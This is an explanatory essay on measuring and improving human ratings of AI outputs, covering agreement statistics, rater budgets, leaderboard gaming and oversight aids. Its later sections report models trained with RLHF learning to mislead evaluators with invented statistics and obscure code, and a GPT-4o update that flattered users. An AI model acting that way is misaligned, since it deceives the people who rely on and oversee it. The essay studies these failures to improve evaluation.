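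Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is low here because the raters disagree so much about rejections. The second rater rejected only five of the ten outputs that the first rejected. If the ratings are meant to catch bad outputs, that disagreement matters more than the 90% overall agreement.

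Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the raters had both accepted 45 outputs, both rejected 45 and disagreed on 10, they would still agree on 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. They may have been equally careful in both cases. Evaluators therefore shouldn't compare kappas from sets with very different shares of bad outputs. Publishing the four counts (85, 5, 5 and 5 in the first example) lets readers calculate any measure of agreement.

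Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For ratings on a scale, it can treat the difference between a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than the difference between a 1 and a 5. For the 100 outputs above, alpha is 0.45.

Researchers often call these numbers "fair" or "moderate", but the cut-offs are conventions. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how researchers report human evaluations, calls a kappa of 0.52 "fair" in one passage and kappas of 0.25 to 0.3 "moderate" in another. The study's own coders agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions but only 69% of multiple-choice questions with a single answer. The kappas were almost the same, 0.51 and 0.52, because people agree by chance less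 often when they have more options.

The level of agreement needed depends on how the ratings will be used. Two raters with a kappa of 0.44 may be good enough to compare systems over a thousand outputs, where individual disagreements partly cancel out, but it would be reckless to let either of them decide alone which medical answers patients see. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, notes that agreement about generated text usually falls below the level considered acceptable on most scales. It also cites the view that maximizing agreement may be the wrong goal because language varies so much.

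### Why a majority can be wrong

Evaluators often collect several verdicts on each output and take the majority. Suppose each rater independently approves a particular wrong output with probability 0.65. A majority of three approves it if all three do or exactly two do:

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.275 + 0.444 = 0.72

With nine raters, the probability rises to 0.83. Extra raters make the majority more accurate only if each of them is more likely than not to reject the output:

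| Raters | Majority approves if each rater does so with probability 0.65 | Majority approves if each rater does so with probability 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

These figures apply to one output. A false approval rate is an average over many wrong outputs, some with obvious errors and some with subtle ones, so it can't simply be used in place of the 0.65. Suppose half the wrong outputs have subtle errors, which each rater approves with probability 0.95, and half have obvious errors, which each rater approves with probability 0.35. The average is also 0.65, but a majority of nine approves nearly all the outputs with subtle errors and only 17% of those with obvious errors, or about 59% overall. Adding raters makes approval less likely when most people would notice the error and more likely when most would miss it.

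The calculation also assumes that one rater's mistake on an output doesn't make another rater's mistake on it more likely. This assumption fails when raters learned the subject from the same outdated guide. In the extreme case, they agree perfectly, always approving or rejecting together. Nine such raters approve the wrong output with probability 0.65, just as one would, so paying for the other eight adds no information.

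Shared errors also weaken the evidence from a unanimous verdict. Suppose half of all outputs are correct, and each rater approves 90% of correct outputs and 65% of wrong ones. If nine raters approve an output and their errors are independent, it is about 95% likely to be correct. If they always vote together, it is only 58% likely to be correct, the same as after a single approval. The nine ratings look identical in both cases, so the evaluator needs outputs with known answers to tell whether errors are shared. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) likewise advises managers to make every effort to obtain the correct label when a task has one, even if only for a sample.

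### When several ratings are reasonable

Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times (2026), the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline. A third reviewer could break the tie, but the organisers would still need to decide whether the chatbot is meant to state the rules or to help people apply.

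An agreement figure doesn't show whether raters disagree because of carelessness, unclear instructions or real differences of opinion. An evaluator can learn more by asking raters for their reasons and having them rate a sample again some weeks later. Raters who contradict their earlier verdicts are probably inconsistent or unsure. If raters give the same verdicts again, the evaluator can clarify the instructions and repeat the test. If they still disagree with each other after that, the disagreement may reflect the outputs themselves, for example a joke that amuses some people and annoys others.

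Sometimes a single rater finds more than one answer reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. For example, a comment may be toxic if meant seriously but harmless if meant as a joke, and the rater may be unable to tell which. If the form allows only "yes" or "no", the rater has to pick one, and people and model judges may make that choice differently.

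An invented example shows how this can mislead someone choosing a model judge. Asked whether a comment is toxic, 30% of people think only "yes" is reasonable, 40% think only "no" is, and 30% would accept either. When they have to choose, people in doubt say "no". The evaluator asks two model judges the same question many times:

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Says "yes" when forced to choose | Accepts "yes" as reasonable |
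|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Judge B matches people perfectly on the forced answers, while judge A is 30 points off. But A interprets the comment as people do, and differs only in answering "yes" when in doubt. If a moderator wants to remove any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, A makes the right decision and B makes the wrong one.

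Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. On the toxicity task, standard forced-choice validation ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. When the researchers allowed for several reasonable answers, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions to keep or remove comments were 30% less consistent with people's.

That result depends on an assumption about which other answers the human raters would have accepted, because the datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers tried a range of values for the chance that someone who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and took the range from the judges' own behaviour. The experiments therefore show that forcing raters to choose one label can lead to a bad choice of judge, but not how often this happens with real raters.

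The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Without that instruction, some raters will use "maybe" to mean that they haven't read closely enough. Where this option isn't practical, evaluators can ask raters to tick every answer they consider reasonable. Evaluators who already have forced choices can take a small sample of items and collect both a forced choice and every reasonable answer for each. In the experiments, 100 of these items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data.

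### Deciding whose view counts

A single average can hide differences between groups. Suppose a company asks 100 people whether a chatbot's joke about a regional accent is offensive. Eight of the 80 people without the accent say yes, and so do 14 of the 20 people who have it. Overall, 22% call the joke offensive, so a majority vote labels it not offensive. The 22% depends on whom the company recruited. With equal numbers from both groups, it would have been about 40%.

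Reporting groups separately makes sense when the ratings are meant to measure people's reactions and a difference between the groups could change the decision. The company should choose the groups before looking at the ratings, since anyone who compares enough groups will find a difference by chance. It also needs enough people in each group. If 14 of 20 people in a group like a response, that is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 90%. The company can recruit extra people from a small group and then give each person in that group less weight in the overall average.

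Separate figures are less useful as a final answer when the question is factual. If pharmacists and patients disagree about whether a chatbot recommended a safe dose, at least one group is mistaken. The evaluator should find out which before publishing a safety rate.

Even with precise figures for every group, the company still has to decide what to do with the joke. It could follow the majority of its users, or the majority of people with the accent, or block anything that offends most members of any group. It can use ratings to work out what each rule would block, but choosing a rule depends on its values. Guerdan and colleagues leave the choice to whoever uses the ratings, so a moderator can decide to treat ambiguous comments as toxic. Tallam gives the example of raters split over whether a customer service bot should offer a refund at once or suggest troubleshooting first. She argues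 that this is a business decision, which a company shouldn't leave to a vote among hired annotators.

### Splitting a budget between outputs and raters

An evaluator who can collect 1,000 ratings could get one rating for each of 1,000 outputs or 20 ratings for each of 50. The better split depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate.

Suppose the aim is to estimate the average difference in quality between two systems. The difference varies from task to task with variance v_task, and raters' judgements of the difference on any one task vary with variance v_rater. With N tasks and K independent ratings per task, the variance of the estimated average is

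v_task / N + v_rater / (N × K)

The total number of ratings, N × K, is fixed, so the second term is the same however the evaluator splits the budget. Only the first term changes, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If the standard deviation is 10 points between tasks and 12 points between raters, 1,000 ratings give:

| Tasks | Ratings per task | Variance from tasks | Variance from raters | Standard error (points) |
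|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.144 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.144 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.00 | 0.144 | 1.46 |

Real ratings can show the same pattern. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared rating a set of documents once with rating half as many documents twice. Rating more documents once consistently produced more stable rankings of the systems.

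New tasks can cost money too, though. If each task costs c_task to prepare and each rating costs c_rater, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

K = √[(c_task / c_rater) × (v_rater / v_task)]

If an expert charges $90 to write a task, a rating costs $10, and the two variances are equal, the best number of ratings per task is three. If tasks cost almost nothing, the formula gives a number below one, and the evaluator should collect one rating per task.

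When raters label single outputs, however, each label has to be accurate. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), researchers tested using crowd workers' labels to check explanations of what individual neurons in a neural network respond to. One or two raters per input made the best use of most budgets. The researchers chose two raters for each of 90 inputs, which cost about $0.72 per explanation.

Capturing the range of opinion takes more raters. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic, and a model predicts exactly 60%. An evaluator who asks three people can only observe 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the perfect prediction will appear wrong by 23 points on average. With 20 people, the average apparent error falls to 9 points. Adding more comments makes the estimate of this average error more precise but doesn't reduce the error, because absolute errors can't be negative and so don't cancel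 out.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) tested different splits in a simulation. The researchers fitted simulated raters to five datasets, including social media comments rated for toxicity and chatbot conversations rated for safety. They then simulated two models, one that answered like the human raters and another that answered the same way but with some answers altered. A split counted as reliable if a statistical test could tell the two models apart.

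For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance. The smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty explain in a later summary, *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), that the best split between items and raters depends on the measure. If evaluators only check whether a model matches the majority label, adding items generally helps more than adding raters, because extra raters often don't change the majority. If the measure compares the full range of answers, more raters per item are better. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* (2026) reported that reliable benchmarks need at least ten raters per example, but that claim is too strong for majority labels.

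The simulation treated every rating as independent, but real raters usually judge many items, so one strict rater can lower the scores of a whole batch. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by resampling real ratings. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Keeping those batches together raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in majority-label accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

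The new analysis also complicates the advice about majority labels, because the best number of raters per item for accuracy varied by dataset. It was one on the toxicity data, 40 on the chatbot conversations, and 100 on a dataset about offensiveness with raters from 21 countries. Closely divided opinion may be one reason some datasets need more raters. If 55% of people find a comment offensive, most of a three-person panel will find it inoffensive about 43% of the time, compared with about 16% for a panel of 101.

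These numbers aren't targets for other evaluations. The researchers often simulated larger panels by reusing the same real ratings, and they list the number of raters that gave the lowest p-value, so other numbers may do nearly as well. They also altered 30% of the weaker model's answers, which makes the difference fairly easy to find. When they altered only 20%, even 50,000 ratings were not enough to detect the difference in majority-label accuracy on the chatbot conversations. These studies call a comparison reliable if repeating it would probably give the same result, but the raters could still all share a bias.

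An evaluator can decide how to balance the number of outputs against the number of raters per output by running a pilot with a few dozen outputs and ten or more raters for each. If the raters mostly agree, the main study can use one or two raters per output and spend the rest of the budget on more outputs. If the raters are often closely divided, the evaluator needs more of them per output or should stop reducing their answers to one label.

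### Gaps in published evaluations

Mei and colleagues examined 284 papers on long-form text generation from major language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and found that 46% reported a measure of agreement between raters. Among papers with more than one rater, the share was 51%. Tallam accurately cites this study as showing that more than half of the papers didn't report whether their reviewers agreed.

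Agreement may mean little if raters settled every output by discussion, so a missing agreement figure isn't always a fault. But only about 30% of the papers explained how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote. The researchers gave credit for any information, however thin, so the papers may be less informative than these percentages suggest. Their coding is also uncertain, because they measured their coders' agreement on just five papers.

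Reporting was probably worse in the past. *Evaluation of Text Generation* cites a 2019 review in which 18% of 135 papers analysed agreement, and *LongEval* (2023) found that 12 of 44 papers on long summaries did so. The three reviews covered different kinds of papers, so they show only roughly how much reporting has improved.

The other omissions make it hard to judge whether a study had enough raters or outputs. The number of raters was missing from 23% of papers, and the number of outputs from 15%. Among papers that reported these numbers, the median was three raters and 170 outputs. About 29% of papers gave no information about who the raters were, so readers can't tell whose opinions the results represent.

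None of the papers used a power analysis, which calculates how much data a study needs for a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. With the variances in the table above, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between systems needs about 480 tasks with one rating each. Collecting five ratings per task would reduce the tasks to about 250 but raise the total number of ratings to more than 1,250. With 170 tasks and three ratings each, the chance of detecting the difference would be about 57%.

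## When ratings are used to train or choose a system

Raters who do well on all these tests can still mislead a developer who uses their ratings to improve a system. Their remaining biases may do little harm when they compare existing systems, because few of those systems happen to produce output that appeals to those biases. But training a system to get higher ratings, or keeping whichever version gets the highest, favors anything that raises the ratings, including output that appeals to the raters' biases.

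The formula for the approval rate shows how this can happen. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If training makes it right 75% of the time, its approval rate rises by 2.5 points. If training instead makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 50% of them, the approval rate rises by 3 points. We can't tell from the approval rate alone which change happened, and training tends towards whichever is easier.

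### Choosing the best of ten versions

Choosing among finished versions has a similar effect. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a system, and each version's rating is the sum of its quality and its appeal to the raters' bias, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 each. Ratings then have a correlation of 0.71 with quality, which would satisfy many evaluators.

The standard deviation of the ratings is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected rating is

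1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18

points above average. Quality and bias vary equally, so each contributes half of this lead, or 1.09 points. The developer sees an improvement of 2.2 points and gets one of 1.1. Choosing by quality itself would have gained 1.54.

The result is worse if the versions differ more in their appeal to bias than in quality, which is likely late in development, when all the versions are about equally capable:

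| Standard deviation of quality | Standard deviation of appeal to bias | Correlation between the two | Winner's lead in rating | Part from quality | Part from bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.6 | 2.48 | −0.19 | 2.67 |

In the last row, the versions that appeal most to raters' biases also tend to be worse, perhaps because they agree with users who are mistaken. The highest-rated version is then slightly worse than the average version.

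Noise also inflates the winner's rating, but new ratings correct for it. Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the ratings in the second row. The winner's expected lead is then 2.67 points, of which 0.89 comes from noise. If new people rate the winner, its expected lead falls to 1.78. But if the new raters share the old ones' bias, half of the remaining lead still comes from bias.

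Ratings are still useful for making a shortlist. In the case shown in the second row, a developer could directly measure the quality of only the three highest-rated versions and keep the best. That version's expected quality would be about 1.4 points above average, close to the 1.54 that measuring all ten would give.

### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a popular way to train language models on ratings. It has three steps:

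1. People rate or compare a collection of outputs.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings.
3. The language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

The third step needs far more ratings than people could provide, so the developer needs a reward model. If the people were biased, the reward model learns their bias and adds its own errors.

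In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong outputs harder to catch. They used two small language models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. They trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

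The other language model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they simulated a rater instead. The simulated rater approved any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as well as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

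Wen and colleagues then had people judge outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. To judge the answers to questions, they hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had the passage and three minutes per answer. To judge the programs, they hired 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. Several people had already established the right answers to the questions with no time limit, and a program counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

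| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs: two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The false approval rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it got wrong can't explain the increase. In the first setting, the evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. The share of evaluators who made more errors after training ranged from 71% in the first setting to 90% in the third. The evidence is weakest for programs, because only ten people judged them (p = 0.049, compared with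 0.003 in both question settings).

The evaluators' explanations suggest why they were misled. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and one included invented statistics that an evaluator gave as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, which led evaluators to rely on their own tests instead of reading it. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test, while the program written after it passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all of the evaluator's.

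To test whether the flawed reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained the models to be correct, using the right answers and the full sets of tests as the reward. People then judged 160 of the original 250 problems for each task. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False approval increased much less than in the main experiment, which suggests that the models learned to mislead people because of the reward rather than because of reinforcement learning itself. The results also show that raters can fail to notice real progress. On the question-answering task, the reward ignored the models' arguments, so these remained unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure.

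### How far the experiment applies

Evaluators had three minutes for passages that take much longer to read (about 15 minutes for 5,000 tokens), so they could only search for relevant lines. They were already wrong more than 40% of the time before training and would have failed the screening checks for raters. People with enough time might have caught many of the invented quotations. But the time limit can't explain why evaluators got worse, because it was the same before and after training. Those who evaluated programs spent slightly longer on programs written after training, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540.

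A more serious doubt is that the models may not have seen the passage. Wen and colleagues list the question-answering model's input as the question and answer options, without mentioning the passage. The reward model for arguments also received the answer and its argument. If neither model saw the passage, the reward model couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one, and the question-answering model could do little more than guess from the options. Writing persuasive arguments would then have been the easiest way to get a higher reward. The model trained on correctness did get better, so some improvement was possible, but a model with the passage might have improved more.

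The programming result also depends on the simulated rater. Training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, so it isn't surprising that they later passed other simple tests. The experiment shows what can happen when the training checks are as shallow as the final evaluators' checks, but it is weaker evidence about training on human ratings of programs.

A larger model may be able to improve its accuracy more, but it may also be better at defending wrong answers. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger, because both of its models were small by 2024 standards and very small by today's.

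Developers can test their own systems for the problem by measuring the false approval rate on the same questions before and after training. Wen and colleagues warn that looking at a few examples may not be enough, because developers can be misled too.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

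In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the clicks' contribution is uncertain.

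OpenAI's standard tests had mostly looked good before the release, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test had seemed to like it. In such tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was checking the update partly with the same kind of feedback it had used for training. If that feedback favoured flattery, the test would too. Users may have reported their preferences accurately, but OpenAI needed to know whether the update was good for them.

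Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged flattery, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

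OpenAI's testers had noticed something that the A/B test didn't measure, and OpenAI could have followed up their concern with a test for flattery. But this one case doesn't show that testers' impressions are generally reliable, and OpenAI didn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

OpenAI promised to add such tests to its release process and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It also planned an optional trial phase for interested users, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and said it would revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. The last change may help if users tire of flattery, but someone who has followed flattering advice for a year may still be satisfied with it.

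### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also optimise against ratings on a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena converts visitors' votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A))

On the scale used for the published scores, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 50-point lead about 57%.

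Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site under false names. They counted 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. A company could publish the score of its best version and keep the others private. They argued that this inflates the published score, because the highest of several scores tends to be high partly by chance.

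The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated versions of a model with an average score of 1,200 and took the highest score. They reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in their main discussion. The site's operators, now called Arena, objected that the gain depended on how much the simulated versions varied, and that the researchers had chosen this variation arbitrarily. Arena estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and that new votes soon remove this gain.

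By a rough calculation, luck alone could produce a figure of this size. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 identical versions would on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model to the site twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a company can exploit ordinary noise by publishing only the higher score. With intervals of about ±21 points, picking the higher-scoring of two identical versions would add about 6 points on average, until new votes corrected it.

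In a second test, two versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so voters may really have preferred one version. A real preference would persist among new voters with the same tastes. Arena says that any large gain must therefore come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best one is good. But votes only measure which version people prefer, and they may prefer it because its answers are longer or more cheerful.

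The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to the leaderboard was different from the one it released to the public. The leaderboard's operators said in a statement, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025) on his blog, that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the submitted version "to optimize for human preference". They added the released version to the leaderboard and said they would change their rules.

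Companies whose models appear more often on Chatbot Arena also collect more of its users' requests, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a fixed amount of training data from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a model judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that people would have voted the same way. It still shows that a model can improve on one kind of request without improving much on others.

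The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues called the testing policy undisclosed and said that only some companies had benefited. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. Both had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. The case for correcting inflated scores doesn't depend on who knew about the policy, because a score chosen as the best of many is too high even if every developer can choose its score that way.

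### Correcting votes for style

The operators had already tried to remove one kind of bias from the scores. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), published under the name of the group that ran the site at the time, they added measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ·z))

Here z measures the differences in style between the two answers, and γ measures how much those differences affect votes. For length, z starts from the difference divided by the sum of the two lengths. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS also counted headings, lists and bold text. The calculation estimates γ together with the strengths, so the corrected β reflects how often a model would win if both answers had the same style.

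Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If each measure has a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. The top model stayed first after the correction, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

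These rankings aren't necessarily more accurate, because the correction may take credit away from a model for useful explanations. LMSYS acknowledged that length and quality can go together, for example when an answer to a reasoning question sets out its steps. The features are also hard to separate. Lists had a coefficient of 0.111 when LMSYS ignored length but only 0.031 when it included length, presumably because longer answers contain more lists. LMSYS planned randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly, as a matched-version test does.

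Such a correction also covers only the features someone has thought to measure. If longer answers no longer win votes, a developer can still win them with a warmer tone. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, described an extension that also corrects for emoji and for how positive or negative an answer sounds. They warned that cheerful answers might also be better ones, so this correction too could penalize real quality.

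### Arena's current practice

Companies may still test several unreleased versions at once. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena shares the results privately and then removes the versions from the site. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and suggested a limit of three versions at a time, but the policy requires neither.

Arena has acted on the other complaints. Since September 2025, if a company tested a model anonymously before releasing it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for luck but not for bias. A company that publishes a score before the model's general release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can test it again.

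Arena has also changed its corrections over time. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it went back to uncorrected scores on the leaderboard for AI models that search the web in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had been answering before, and it corrected for both.

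Arena no longer relies on votes alone to rank AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. A leaderboard launched in June 2026 also uses evidence of what happened during the task, such as whether users downloaded the resulting files or asked the agent to try again. These measures can also reward the wrong thing. One originally scored agents on whether they fixed a mistake as soon as a user corrected them, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that made none got no credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure to count every step it could judge.

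## Helping raters or replacing them

The right remedy depends on how raters go wrong. A clearer scoring guide won't help if nine raters all miss the same legal error, and an extra hour per answer won't help if raters disagree because the guide is vague.

| Fault | Remedy | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Scores scatter around the right answer | Add raters or define the criteria more precisely | A second panel gives nearly the same average |
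| Raters score the same content higher for its tone or source | Hide the source and put all outputs in one style | Matched versions now get the same scores |
| Raters approve errors they could have found | Split outputs into claims, supply the sources and allow more time | The false approval rate falls on new test outputs |
| The result that matters isn't visible in the output | Run the code or measure what happens to users | The evaluator has outcomes to compare with the ratings |

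When raters have several faults, it makes sense to work from the bottom of the table upwards. A better panel isn't needed to judge whether code runs if a computer can run it, and reviewers judged research ideas more easily once somebody had carried them out. Extra raters come last because they multiply the cost of every other remedy. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a test of model judges in seven languages, used trained annotators who compared pairs of answers on five criteria, checked facts where necessary and explained every verdict. Each pair took an annotator 12 minutes, or about $5 at roughly $25 an hour, so nine annotators would cost about $45 per pair.

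Splitting an output into claims helps raters find errors, but it also gives them more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a rater checks a ten-sentence summary against its source, catches 90% of false sentences and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. The chance of rejecting a summary with no errors is then

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18

or 18%. A second person can review only the flagged sentences. If this person clears nine out of ten false alarms and upholds nine out of ten real errors, the chance of rejecting a correct summary falls to about 2%, and the two of them still catch 81% of false sentences.

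To test whether sources or extra time help raters, an evaluator can give them to a randomly chosen half of the raters. Suppose each half judges 100 wrong outputs, one per rater, and the raters without help approve 40 while those with help approve 25. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 28. The help probably works, but the evaluator would need a larger test to know whether it is worth doubling the time per rating.

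### Critiques and debate

Some outputs are too long or technical for raters to check even with the sources in front of them. A language model can then help raters find the parts that matter.

A written critique lists faults that a model claims to have found in an output, and the rater checks whether each one is real. A rater with ten minutes to approve 400 lines of code may never look closely at line 212. If a critique claims that line 212 accepts an empty password, the rater can test that in a minute.

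Critiques can also make raters careless when they contain no complaints. Suppose raters working alone approve 40% of wrong outputs. With critiques, they approve only 10% of wrong outputs when the critique identifies the error, but 60% when it doesn't, because they assume that the model would have found any problem. If critiques identify the error in a share p of wrong outputs, the false approval rate is

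f = 0.10p + 0.60(1 − p)

At p = 0.6, f is 30%, so the critic helps. At p = 0.2, f is 50%, and raters would do better alone. At p = 0.4, raters do equally well with or without the critic. A critic that works well on one system's mistakes may therefore do harm with a newer system whose mistakes are subtler. The risk is probably greatest when the same model writes both the output and the critique, because it may lack the knowledge to detect its own error.

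Critiques can also contain invented faults, which may persuade raters to reject correct outputs. An evaluator should therefore measure the true and false approval rates, with and without critiques, on the same kind of test outputs.

In a debate, two models argue for different answers to the same question. Both have access to the evidence, such as a long report that the rater has no time to read. Each model then replies to the other's argument, and the rater decides which answer is right.

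The case for debate rests on the assumption that exposing a false argument is easier than defending it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a rater accepted a wrong answer partly because the argument for it included invented statistics. An opponent with access to the passage could have pointed out that it didn't contain those figures. The rater would then only have had to search for them, which is quicker than reading the whole passage.

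Debate works only if the rater can settle the points on which the models disagree. If both models quote real sentences but disagree about what a technical term means, a layperson may choose the better writer. Debate also can't correct an error both models share, since neither will challenge it, and it can't produce the right answer if both options are wrong. An evaluator can reduce the advantage of a more skilful debater by swapping the models' sides on half the questions, and can use software to check that quotations appear in the source.

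A fair test of debate compares raters who read a debate with raters who spend the same time searching the evidence themselves. Otherwise, any improvement could come from the extra time. The test should include questions on which the more persuasive model has to defend the wrong answer, because a good average on easier questions could hide failures on these.

### Anchoring on a suggested rating

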